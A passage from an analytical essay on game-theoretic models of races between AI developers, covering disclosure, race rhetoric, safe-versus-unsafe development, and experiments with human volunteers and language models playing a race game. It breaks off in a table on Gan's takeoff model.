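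In this model, players are more careful when they have more competitors, provided that none of them values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. With many rivals, relaxing precautions slightly is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each player as before. In the example where players value winning a tenth as much as they fear a catastrophe, the probability of a catastrophe falls from 6.7 percent with two players to 2.6 percent with ten. Greater decisiveness makes players less careful. With two players, the same valuation and a decisiveness of 30, the probability is 42 percent.

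These figures describe the safest equilibrium, but there is always a much worse one, in which every firm drops all its restrictions. If all its rivals have done so, a firm gains nothing by keeping its own. Polborn cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who argued that people in such situations tend to settle on the best equilibrium, and adds that it is the only one that remains if the firms move in turn. If they move at the same time, the outcome may depend on what each firm expects the others to do.

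### What rivals know about each other's capability

Firms also have to guess how far their rivals have got. After the Second World War, Albert Einstein said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites the remark and models how such knowledge affects the risk of disaster. The competitors in that paper are states, but a preliminary draft for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), applied the same model to firms as well.

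Each of two competitors starts with some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the two performances, competitor 1 wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

The parameter $m$ measures decisiveness, as $d$ does in Tullock's rule, but $m$ applies to the difference between the competitors and $d$ to the ratio. The winner then uses the technology and succeeds with a probability equal to its level of safety. Success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-\eta$ to the loser, where $\eta$ is the hostility between them, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. When $\eta$ is close to 1, a rival's success is therefore almost as bad for the loser as a disaster.

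Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three conditions. Under *no information*, competitors do not know even their own capability. Under *private information*, each knows its own capability but not its rival's, and under *public information*, each knows both.

The race usually becomes more dangerous as small leads become more decisive. Suppose two competitors are level and one of them lowers its safety by 0.1, accepting an extra ten percentage points of disaster risk if it wins. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52 percent if $m$ is 1, to 65 percent if $m$ is 6 and to 88 percent if $m$ is 20. Under no information and under private information, the risk of disaster rises with $m$ unless it is zero. Under public information, the risk is higher when the best performer is certain to win than when luck decides everything, but it may not rise with every increase in $m$ between those extremes.

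The effect of disclosure is clearest when the better performer always wins and both competitors know the capability gap between them. The leader's safety then equals the gap divided by the hostility, $\eta$, up to a maximum of 1. If the hostility is 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can be completely safe, one that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety of 0.5, and one that is only 0.09 ahead chooses 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster.

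In the middle case, the leader is 0.45 ahead, and if it were any safer, the laggard would gain by overtaking it. At the leader's current level of safety, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.05 to draw level, and winning that way would be worth 0.05. Letting the leader win would be worth the same, because the laggard would receive a tenth of 0.5.

Disclosure therefore makes the race safer if it reveals a wide gap and more dangerous if it reveals a narrow one. When competitors know only their own capability, a strong one can usually be careful because it is probably ahead. A weak one doesn't learn that it has no realistic chance, so it keeps taking risks. In a simulation with high hostility, Emery-Xu and colleagues found public information more dangerous than private information only when $m$ was above about 6. Below that, disclosure made the race safer because laggards who could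 see that they were far behind stopped taking shortcuts.

Having no information was always at least as safe as having private information. A competitor that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting corners would help or just put a victory at risk. Real laboratories surely know something about their own work, so the no-information condition is mostly useful as a benchmark.

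Whether AI firms should reveal their progress depends on how AI advances. Emery and colleagues suggest that if applying more computing power to known methods is enough to produce transformative AI, small leads may be highly decisive, and firms would reduce the danger by concealing their performance. If progress depends on unpredictable ideas, races are less decisive and disclosure is more likely to help. They add that decisiveness may change during a race, so openness that works early on could become harmful later.

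Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with three historical cases. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The launch showed the United States that it had a close rival, so it sped up its own delayed programme and had a satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, without setting off a race with its rivals. The Soviet Union boasted about its production of long-range missiles but showed little proof. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds by 1959, and the United States began a rapid build-up. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than a thousand.

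These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that it is correct. The missile case also fits the model poorly. Competitors in the model are unsure about each other but start with accurate odds, whereas the United States badly overestimated its rival. The build-up therefore shows the harm from overestimating a rival more than the harm from secrecy.

Hostility can also change how a laggard responds to a wide gap. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another strategic model of races between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing related work, report that a larger gap reduces risk when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high.

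The model fixes the value of winning at 1, so disclosure of a rival's progress never changes a firm's belief about whether there is a prize. This omission matters for a hybrid payoff because a successful demonstration may change that belief. If a laboratory showed that its system could improve its own successor with little human help, its rivals would learn how far behind they were, and some that had doubted there was a prize would start to believe in it.

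### Whether talk of a race can create one

If beliefs can cause a race, talking about a race may help cause one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater risk of conflict. It also observed that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy. Slides from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2019) described AI at the time as many competitions with changing leaders, but raised the possibility of a different kind of race once general AI seemed imminent and leadership unassailable. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh takes up his description of a race to decisive strategic advantage as a "dangerous fiction" and warns that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

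The example of the believer and the sceptic supports part of this claim. If talk of a decisive lead persuades both firms to give it a five percent chance, total effort rises from 50 to 200 billion dollars, even if there was never a prize. But the belief becomes true only if the extra effort takes the firms past whatever minimum capability a decisive advantage requires.

Hearing that a rival is racing affects a firm differently from hearing that there is a prize. A firm that sees no prize spends less when its rival is aggressive. If two sceptics each mistook the other for a believer and expected it to spend 64 billion, each would spend only 16 billion, and their total spending would fall from 50 to 32 billion until they noticed their mistake. By contrast, a believer that learned its rival was about to spend 36 billion instead of 16 billion would raise its own spending from 64 to 84 billion.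 In a contest over money, then, "they are racing, so we must" is a good reason to spend more only for a firm that already believes in the prize.

The believer also has a reason to keep quiet, because by its own estimate its expected profit falls from 256 billion dollars to 100 billion once its sceptical rival is convinced. Public warnings about a race make more sense if they are aimed at people who can provide money or favourable rules. CSET's *Mainframes*, an analysis of AI rhetoric from Georgetown University, found that the Americans who most often used the image of a competition to motivate action came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. A company that uses this image to raise money may inadvertently convince its rivals.

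Fear of a rival matters more when firms are deciding whether to hold back. In Polborn's model, a player who expects everyone else to drop their restrictions will drop its own, whatever it thinks of the prize, so the expectation can fulfil itself. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, reaches a similar conclusion about the decision to build a superintelligent system at all. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither built. The post argues that a large enough risk of losing control of the system turns this into a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to build if the other builds.

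Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1, and losing control −9 to both sides, and nothing changes if neither builds. If both build, each is equally likely to win. The tipping point in the post's model is then a 10 percent risk of losing control. At a 5 percent risk, a side gains by building even if its rival holds back, so rhetoric makes no difference. At 20 percent, if the rival holds back, building has an expected value of −1 and holding back is worth 0. If the rival builds, building is worth −1.8 and holding back −2.6. A side should then build only if it thinks its rival is more than 56 percent likely to build.

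At a risk of 12 percent, just above the tipping point, a side will race if it suspects even a 19 percent chance that the other will. A few alarming speeches could plausibly raise suspicion that far, and a side that raced in response would confirm the other's fears. Talk of a race is most likely to be self-fulfilling in such cases, where both sides would rather hold back but neither is confident that the other will.

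These numbers depend on how much the decision-makers value winning. A reader of the post objects that for an individual leader, superintelligence could mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. If winning were as good as losing control is bad, the tipping point would rise from 10 to 50 percent, and the race would still be a prisoner's dilemma under most estimates of the risk. The post also accepts that each side would need a way to verify that the other was holding back.

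A firm can't conclude that racing is wise just because others are racing. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that AI developers may be going fast even where speed is not clearly good for them, let alone for anyone else. In an earlier TIME essay, she compared them to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint because he thinks Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully. He would not have this reason if he were sure that Bob would walk.

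Transformer finds less of a race with China, the rival that American rhetoric most often invokes, than that rhetoric suggests. China's main national AI strategy focuses on spreading AI through the economy and mentions neither general AI nor superintelligence. In its latest five-year plan, China says only that it will explore ways to develop general AI, and the government has not centralised control of the country's computing power, which a serious state programme would require. However, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say that they want to build general AI. The evidence counts against an open national race but cannot rule out a hidden one, because public plans reveal little about secret ones.

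There is less evidence that the rhetoric has changed what China does. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the US action plan, which opened by declaring a race for global dominance in AI, had made it much harder for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one person's account, but it describes how the prophecy could become self-fulfilling, as a rival country's rhetoric weakens the domestic case for caution.

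## Revenue in each round against a prize at the end

The hybrid payoff doesn't account for how long the race lasts. In the earlier example with three firms, the expected prize was 180 billion dollars, twice the revenue pool. If the pool is one year's revenue and the race lasts two years, the expected prize averages 90 billion dollars a year, the same as total customer revenue. If the race lasts twenty years, it averages 9 billion a year, a tenth of that revenue. Two firms that agree on the size and likelihood of the prize may therefore behave very differently if one thinks it is near.

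*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this comparison. Two firms race for supremacy in a field of AI, and reaching it takes $W$ rounds of careful development. Customers pay a total of $b$ in each round, which the firms divide in proportion to their speed. The firm that finishes first also wins a prize $B$, which the firms split if they finish together.

In every round each firm chooses safe or unsafe development. A safe firm pays a cost $c$ and moves at speed 1. An unsafe firm avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed $s$, so it needs only $W/s$ rounds. But it runs two risks:

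- **Setback.** A firm that is unsafe throughout has a probability $p_r$ of a setback that destroys everything it has earned, including the prize. A firm that is unsafe half the time bears half the risk.
- **Detection.** In each unsafe round there is a probability $p_{fo}$ that someone finds out. Nobody then uses the firm's products in that round, so it loses the revenue but keeps its progress towards the prize.

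In the main example, $b$ is 4, $B$ is 10,000, $c$ is 1 and $s$ is 1.5. With these values, an undetected unsafe firm facing a safe rival takes 60 percent of the revenue and, barring a setback, the whole prize. This is a hybrid payoff in which speed replaces effort. The revenue has a decisiveness of 1, and the prize has infinite decisiveness because any lead at the finish wins all of it.

### How many rounds away the prize is

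Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round, so the prize adds $B/W$ to each round of a safe winner and $sB/W$ to each round of an unsafe winner, who finishes sooner. With the numbers above, $B/W$ equals $b$ at $W$ = 2,500. A race is *early* when $B/W$ is far above $b$ and *late* when it is far below. A race of 100 rounds is early, since the prize is worth 100 per round and customers pay 4. A race of a million rounds is late, since the prize is worth only 0.01 per round.

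The table shows a firm's average payoff per round if the risk of a setback is 60 percent and the risk of detection is 10 percent.

| Length of race $W$ | Both safe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.00 | 0.84 | 60.86 | 30.79 |
| 2,500 | 3.00 | 0.84 | 3.26 | 1.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The race of 100 rounds is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm earns more from unsafe development whatever its rival does, yet both would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe. In the race of a million rounds, safe development earns a firm more whatever its rival does.

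The point where $B/W$ equals $b$, at 2,500 rounds, is a useful reference, but behaviour does not change there because the firms are still in a prisoner's dilemma. Safety becomes the better choice against a safe rival at about 7,400 rounds, and against an unsafe rival only at 62,500. Between these two lengths the race is a stag hunt, in which each firm does best by matching its rival.

The model assumes that everyone knows $W$ and that the prize exists. A firm that gives the prize a probability $q$ of existing would instead compare $qB/W$ with $b$. A firm that gives a four percent chance to a prize 100 rounds away therefore has as much reason to hurry, and can be as hard to restrain, as one that is certain of the same prize 2,500 rounds away.

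### Which strategies spread

Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and sometimes copy one another, more often when the other has earned more, rather than firms that calculate an equilibrium. A developer can be always safe, always unsafe or *conditionally safe*, which means it starts safe and then repeats its rival's previous move. When the risk of a setback is 60 percent, unsafe developers take over in short races, and the other two types prevail in long ones. If the risk is above roughly 80 percent, unsafe development disappears in races of any length.

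Of two strategies, the *risk-dominant* one spreads more easily. It is the one a firm would choose if its rival were equally likely to use either. In the table's example, always being safe becomes risk-dominant over always being unsafe at about 21,700 rounds. Conditional safety does so at only 2,900, because a conditionally safe firm loses ground to an unsafe rival in the first round and then gets an equal share of the revenue.

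Han and colleagues' model probably makes conditional safety look better than it should. They tie the risk of a setback to how often a firm is unsafe, but they leave that risk out of the payoff for a conditionally safe firm, even when the firm copies an unsafe rival for nearly the whole race. If the firm bears the risk, its advantage begins at about 19,200 rounds instead of 2,900.

### Two thresholds in an early race

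When the prize is near, revenue is too small to matter and the model reduces to two short calculations. If both firms are safe, each expects $B/(2W)$ per round. If both are unsafe, each expects $(1-p_r)\,sB/(2W)$. The firms are better off safe when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

With $s$ = 1.5, this threshold is 0.33, because racing brings the prize 1.5 times as fast and a setback risk of one third exactly cancels that gain.

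What firms actually do depends on risk dominance. A safe firm gets half the prize if its rival is safe and nothing if its rival is unsafe. An unsafe firm gets the whole prize in the first case and half in the second, subject to the risk of a setback. Adding up the two cases, safety spreads when

$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W} + \frac{sB}{2W}\right), \quad\text{or}\quad p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

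which is 0.78 at $s$ = 1.5. The factor of three comes from the prize alone. Before speed and risk enter, an unsafe firm collects one and a half prizes over the two cases and a safe firm collects half a prize.

If the risk of a setback is between 33 and 78 percent, firms choose unsafe development even though they would all do better if they all developed safely. Han and colleagues call this range the "dilemma zone". In the "innovation zone" below it, firms race and earn more by racing. In the "compliance zone" above it, the risk is high enough to make firms careful without regulation. In simulated races of 100 rounds, unsafe developers dominated at a risk of 60 percent, while safe and conditionally safe developers dominated at 90 percent.

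The innovation zone exists only because the model counts payoffs per round, which makes a prize worth more the sooner it comes. If firms cared only about their total winnings, the thresholds would be 0 and 0.67. Any risk of a setback would then make joint racing a loss.

A small speed advantage is enough to create the dilemma. If unsafe development were only one percent faster, the zone would run from a 1 percent risk to a 67 percent risk, because even that small lead wins the entire prize. The zone narrows as the speed advantage grows, and if unsafe development were three times as fast, it would run from 67 to 89 percent.

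This depends on the prize being infinitely decisive, so that the faster firm always wins it. If an unsafe firm with a speed of 1.5 instead beats a safe firm with a speed of 1 only with the probability given by Tullock's rule, the upper threshold falls. The lower threshold stays at 0.33 because two equally fast firms have equal chances in either case.

| Decisiveness $d$ | Chance of the faster firm | Risks at which firms race to their own loss |
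|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 33–45% |
| 2 | 69% | 33–55% |
| 5 | 88% | 33–70% |
| infinite | 100% | 33–78% |

A near prize is therefore harmful mostly because it can't be divided. In the model, a setback destroys both revenue and the prize, so an unsafe firm has as much to lose in a late race as in an early one, relative to what it can earn. But in the late race, speed mainly raises the firm's share of customers from 50 to 60 percent, while in the early race it wins the firm the whole prize instead of half.

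More competitors widen the dilemma zone. For $N$ firms, the upper threshold becomes

$$1 - \frac{1}{N H_N\, s}, \qquad H_N = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N}$$

which at $s$ = 1.5 is 0.88 for three firms and 0.94 for five, while the lower threshold stays at 0.33. With more firms in the race, it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe, and one is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize. In Polborn's model, by contrast, more rivals made each player more careful.

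### A distant prize and the effect of detection

If the race takes very long to finish, the prize has almost no effect on the firms' choices, and they compare the revenue they can win with the cost of safety. When unsafe firms face a 10 percent risk of detection, both firms do better by being safe if the risk of a setback is above 49 percent. But by the published formula, conditional safety spreads once that risk is above 25 percent. Between 25 and 49 percent, firms are therefore more careful than is best for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in this range.

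That advice is limited because "social welfare" in the model means the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to customers or bystanders. The advice also depends on the gap between 25 and 49 percent, which appears because the model omits the conditionally safe firm's risk of a setback. With that risk included, conditional safety spreads only above 49 percent, and the zone of excess caution disappears at this rate of detection.

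If the probability of detection rises from 10 to 50 percent in a late race, always being safe beats always being unsafe, even with no risk of a setback. In an early race, the same increase has almost no effect. An unsafe firm that faces a safe rival in a race of 100 rounds expects 150 per round from the prize, before accounting for the risk of a setback, and at most 2.4 from customers, so it would give up little by losing all its sales. Han and colleagues obtain the same thresholds for early races when a detected firm also loses its revenue in later rounds. A punishment that takes away sales but not the prize will not deter a firm that thinks it is close to winning.

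### When a setback also hits the rival

In the model so far, a setback harms only the firm that took the risk. Han and colleagues also consider a version in which the safe rival loses part or all of its payoff too. In an early race, this changes neither threshold, because a safe firm that faces an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has only a little revenue left to lose in a setback.

In a late race, sharing the harm makes unsafe development more common, because a careful firm pays for safety and still loses its revenue when its rival fails. With a 10 percent chance of detection and fully shared harm, conditional safety spreads only when the risk is above 49 percent, up from 25 percent. Always being safe spreads only when the risk is above 70 percent, up from 56 percent.

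In this version, two unsafe firms are still no more dangerous than one, since each keeps its payoff with probability $1-p_r$ whether or not its rival is also unsafe. A catastrophe that nobody survives is closer to a failure that destroys both firms' payoffs than to a private setback. If a failure at either firm did destroy both payoffs, and the failures were independent, two unsafe firms would keep anything only with probability $(1-p_r)^2$. The dilemma zone in an early race would then run from 18 to 71 percent. Firms would have reason to agree on safety at much lower levels of risk, but at most of those levels they would still race without an agreement.

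### A second prize and who competes for it

The revenue in Han and colleagues' model affects only how carefully firms develop. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, examine how an intermediate reward affects the amount they spend and which of them compete at all. In their all-pay contest, if team $i$ spends $x_i$ and its rival spends $x_j$, the team develops AGI first with probability

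$$p_i = a_i\,\frac{x_i}{g_i + x_i + x_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the best chance its technology allows and $g_i$ is the difficulty of the research. Because of this difficulty, it is possible that nobody succeeds.

The teams in this model maximise their chance of winning and stop spending only when they would otherwise expect a loss. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 100 billion dollars, that $g$ is 10 billion for both teams, and that team A has at most a 40 percent chance of winning and team B at most 30 percent. Team A continues until total spending reaches 30 billion (40 billion minus 10 billion). Team B would lose money once total spending passed 20 billion, so it stays out. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the most competitive teams enter a winner-take-all race, and that their number will probably remain small.

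An intermediate prize makes teams spend more. Suppose a team that fails to build AGI may still get a lesser product worth 40 billion, and team A's best chance of this is 40 percent. That adds 16 billion to the most it can expect to earn, so it would now spend 46 billion, and its chance of developing AGI would rise from 30 to 33 percent. This agrees with the earlier result that contested revenue adds to effort, but the effect is especially strong here because Naudé and Dimitri assume that teams spend all the extra income they expect.

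The intermediate prize can also change who competes. If team B's best chance of building the lesser product is 70 percent, B is willing to spend up to 48 billion. Team A then drops out, leaving only B, which is worse at building AGI but better at building something to sell. The chance that anyone develops AGI falls to 25 percent, even though spending has risen by more than half.

The outcome depends as much on what the teams pursue as on the second prize. Without the lesser product, if team A maximised its profit instead of its chance of winning, it would spend only 10 billion on its own, which leaves room for team B. In equilibrium, A spends 7.5 billion and B, which still wants to win and will spend whatever it can cover, spends 12.5 billion. A's pursuit of profit allows a weaker but more determined rival to compete, although total spending falls from 30 to 20 billion.

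Naudé and Dimitri recommend that governments offer second prizes, arguing that more investment will improve the quality of the eventual AGI. They accept that more investment also makes AGI more likely to arrive. But no team in their model chooses a level of safety, so the model gives no reason to expect that the extra money would go into safety.

### Paid volunteers in a short race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the race into a game for paid volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. Each participant played a company racing against one rival, and each saw the other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

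A safe choice moved a company forward by one step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps. The payoffs in each round were those of Han and colleagues' example without detection:

| Own choice | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The company that had advanced further won 100 units, worth two pounds, and companies that tied split the prize. A winner then risked losing everything it had earned in the race. The probability of this loss was the fraction of rounds in which the company had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

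By Han and colleagues' measure, the prize was near. It was worth about 11 units per expected round, nearly three times the 4 units of revenue. Mutual restraint could also make a large difference to what the companies earned. Two companies that were always safe could expect 59 units each, while two that were always unsafe could expect 61 each at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent.

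Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypothesis that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but participants chose unsafe development in 56 percent of decisions after the first round at both levels. Their willingness to take risks, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, did not predict their behaviour either.

The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent made unsafe choices more often, in 64 percent of decisions. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, after seeing how people behaved in the first two, and it differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 percent of it, but only 23 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. The difference in unsafe choices is barely significant in a direct comparison and not significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

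A model in which players imitate one another and respond strongly to payoffs also fits these results poorly. With the same payoffs, it predicts almost universal unsafe play at 10 and 60 percent and almost none at 90. Unsafe play drops at 90 percent in the model because a conditionally safe player falls half a step behind an unsafe rival in the first round and stays there. Only winners can suffer a setback, so losing becomes the safer outcome. Fernández Domingos and Han match the observed behaviour better by assuming that players respond only weakly to payoffs and often switch strategy at random.

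### Whether falling behind makes people reckless

After the planned comparisons showed no effect, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in how the races unfolded. The clearest was that players tended to make unsafe choices after their rival had. In a regression that also accounts for race position and the player's own last choice, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. Some of this may reflect pairs who were reckless from the start. In the preregistered analysis, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the association is weaker and just misses significance.

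The evidence for the effect named in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safely, each further step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This association is just significant (p = 0.048) in a regression that includes the player's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) without it. But when the player had just chosen unsafely and the rival safely, being behind was associated with slightly less unsafe play.

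The effect of a player's position in the race is also hard to separate from the player's willingness to take risks. Unsafe choices move a company forward faster, so reckless players tend to be ahead, which can hide the effect of falling behind or distort its size. An experiment could separate the two by giving randomly chosen players a head start. Until then, the finding about players who fall behind is a reasonable hypothesis, and it agrees with the models in which a competitor takes risks to catch up.

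### The same race with language models

In August 2026 *Humans Are More Diverse* repeated the game with AI language models as the players. It compares seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds, using 60 records of play per model. The human average of 56 percent unsafe choices falls in the middle of a very wide range:

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
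| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

These averages combine different ways of playing. Claude Opus 5 made the unsafe choice almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, so its change in behavior was closer to the predicted one than the humans' was. GPT-5-nano rarely made the unsafe choice at any level of risk. The researchers also sorted all the records into eleven typical patterns of play. The humans showed all eleven, while nearly all the records from the two Claude models fell into two.

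A short description of the company's executive in the instructions strongly affected how the models played. Among the models tested this way, replacing the most cautious description with the most risk-seeking one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The human participants' own taste for risk had made no visible difference. A model that plays recklessly may therefore be following a hint in its instructions rather than acting on a settled attitude to risk.

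Unsafe play did not rise steadily as races grew from three to five players, even though the dilemma zone widens with group size. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16 percent of decisions with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 percent. This is weak evidence in either direction, because each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and adding players also changed the round payoffs and the length of the instructions.

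Falling behind also had no consistent effect. In these larger races, if the instructions didn't describe the executive, GPT-5-nano made unsafe decisions 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. If they described the executive as risk-seeking, it was unsafe more often when leading than when last. As with the humans, this is probably because players who take more risks end up in front.

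The researchers also tested whether a model could follow the game. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven, 41 questions in several wordings. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always gave the correct payoff for a round. But it worked out the current state of the race in only 37 percent of cases, updated that state correctly in 22 percent and calculated expected payoffs correctly in 17 percent. A model can therefore state correctly that unsafe choices raise its risk but fail to track how much risk it has accumulated.

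Its choices also changed with how the game was presented, even though the rules stayed the same. Showing it the correct arithmetic for the current round raised unsafe play from 52 to 61 percent, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. In another test, the researchers replaced the words for safe and unsafe with the letters P and Q and told different stories around the same rules. Unsafe play differed by up to 34 percentage points between stories when P meant safe, but did not differ when Q meant safe. The seven models in the main comparison did not take the comprehension test, so it is unclear how much their choices reflect an understanding of the race.

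Both experiments kept the prize at 100 units, the revenue behind the round payoffs at 4 units, and the expected length at nine rounds, so neither directly tests whether a larger or nearer prize makes competitors less careful. Varying the risk of a setback is no substitute, because it changes the expected loss from unsafe development but not the reward for winning. A direct test could keep the risk at 60 percent and cut the prize from 100 units to 10. The prize would then be worth about 1 unit per expected round instead of 11, well below the revenue from customers.

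## What the prize does to speed and safety

In Han and colleagues' race, a setback mainly hurt the firm that had taken the risk. Gan studies laboratories that all lose everything if any one of them has a catastrophe, and calculates how much faster they go than they would under a rule setting the same pace for all.

### Three laboratories and a shared danger

Gan's model covers a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories go through this period at the same time, and each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety research always gets five percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

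A laboratory that does more research finishes sooner, but the time saved is not proportional to the extra research. Computing power doubles every six months, so a slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches each stage. If a laboratory cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent, the takeoff period lengthens only from 18 to 22 months.

Speed is dangerous because safety research takes time. The *hazard* is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A hazard of one percent a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, which means an 11 percent probability of catastrophe. In the model, a year of safety research removes almost two thirds of the hazard at every later stage. Delay allows more of this research, but it also prolongs exposure to the dangerous systems that already exist. If all three laboratories are on course to finish in 18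 months, an extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.11 through better safety knowledge and raises it by about 0.03 through longer exposure. Gan calls the net reduction, here 0.083, the *value of a month*.

If no catastrophe occurs, each laboratory has a flat stake $B$ wherever it finishes, and one of them also wins the commercial prize $V$. (In Han and colleagues' race, $B$ was the prize.) Let $T_i$ be the number of months laboratory $i$ takes, $H_j$ the cumulative hazard that goes with laboratory $j$'s pace, and $\rho$ the monthly discount rate. With $n$ laboratories, the payoff of laboratory $i$ is

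$$U_i = e^{-(H_1+\dots+H_n)/n}\;e^{-\rho T_i}\,(V p_i + B), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{-\kappa T_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\kappa T_j}}$$

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe occurs, and the second discounts later income. The laboratory's chance of the prize, $p_i$, depends on how its arrival date compares with those of its rivals. The parameter $\kappa$ measures how decisive each month of head start is. Gan sets it at 0.075, which gives a laboratory that arrives a year before both of its rivals a 55 percent chance of the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together.

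### Why a laboratory refuses a month of delay

In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth three times the flat stake, which each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. If the flat stake is 1, three evenly matched laboratories each expect another 1 from the prize, so each has 2 at stake. Arriving a month earlier than the others raises a laboratory's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5 percent of what it has at stake. The laboratory also receives everything a month sooner, which adds 0.25 percent at a discount rate of three percent a year. Saving a month is therefore worth 2.75 percent of what the laboratory has at stake.

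The cost of saving that month is extra danger. Each laboratory contributes a third of the industry's hazard, so if $M$ is the value of a month when all three delay, one laboratory that goes a month faster adds $M/3$ to the hazard. It gains from going faster as long as $M/3$ is less than 2.75 percent, and so it stops speeding up when $M$ reaches about 8.3 percent. In general, a laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if $M$ is at least

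$$n\rho + \kappa\,(n-1)\,\varphi, \qquad \varphi = \frac{V}{V+nB}$$

where $\varphi$ is the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake. (Gan writes $V$, $r$ and $\pi$ for $M$, $\rho$ and $\varphi$.)

The first term is 0.75 percent a month, three times the discount rate, because a laboratory that speeds up endangers all three laboratories' stakes but counts only the threat to its own. Gan calls this the *hazard externality*. The second term, 7.5 percent, comes from the contest for the prize. A common rule removes both influences. If all laboratories move at the same pace, none gets ahead, and a rule that serves all three includes the danger to all three. Under such a rule, the laboratories delay another month whenever that month lowers the hazard by more than the discount rate of 0.25 percent.

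The table shows the outcome under each set of incentives. In the second row, each laboratory still competes for the prize but weighs the danger to its rivals' stakes as heavily as the danger to its own.

| Situation | Required value of a month | Compute for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
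| Racing for a prize that ignores speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Research can continue at a share of 0.06 percent because computing power in the model grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. By then, 0.06 percent of a laboratory's chips can do more than all the chips it had at the start. The result depends on this growth continuing for nearly six years while the laboratories hold back, which seems doubtful if they are no longer releasing much better models to pay for it.

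The common rule also serves only the laboratories. Gan chooses the pace that maximises their combined payoff, without counting the benefits of AI to customers or the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

### How the size of the prize changes the pace

Gan varies the prize's share of the total stake while holding $\kappa$ at 0.075. At 25 percent, the prize equals one laboratory's flat stake. At 50 percent it is three times that stake, and at 75 percent it is nine times.

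| Prize | Prize's share of the stake | Required value of a month | Compute for research | Probability of catastrophe |
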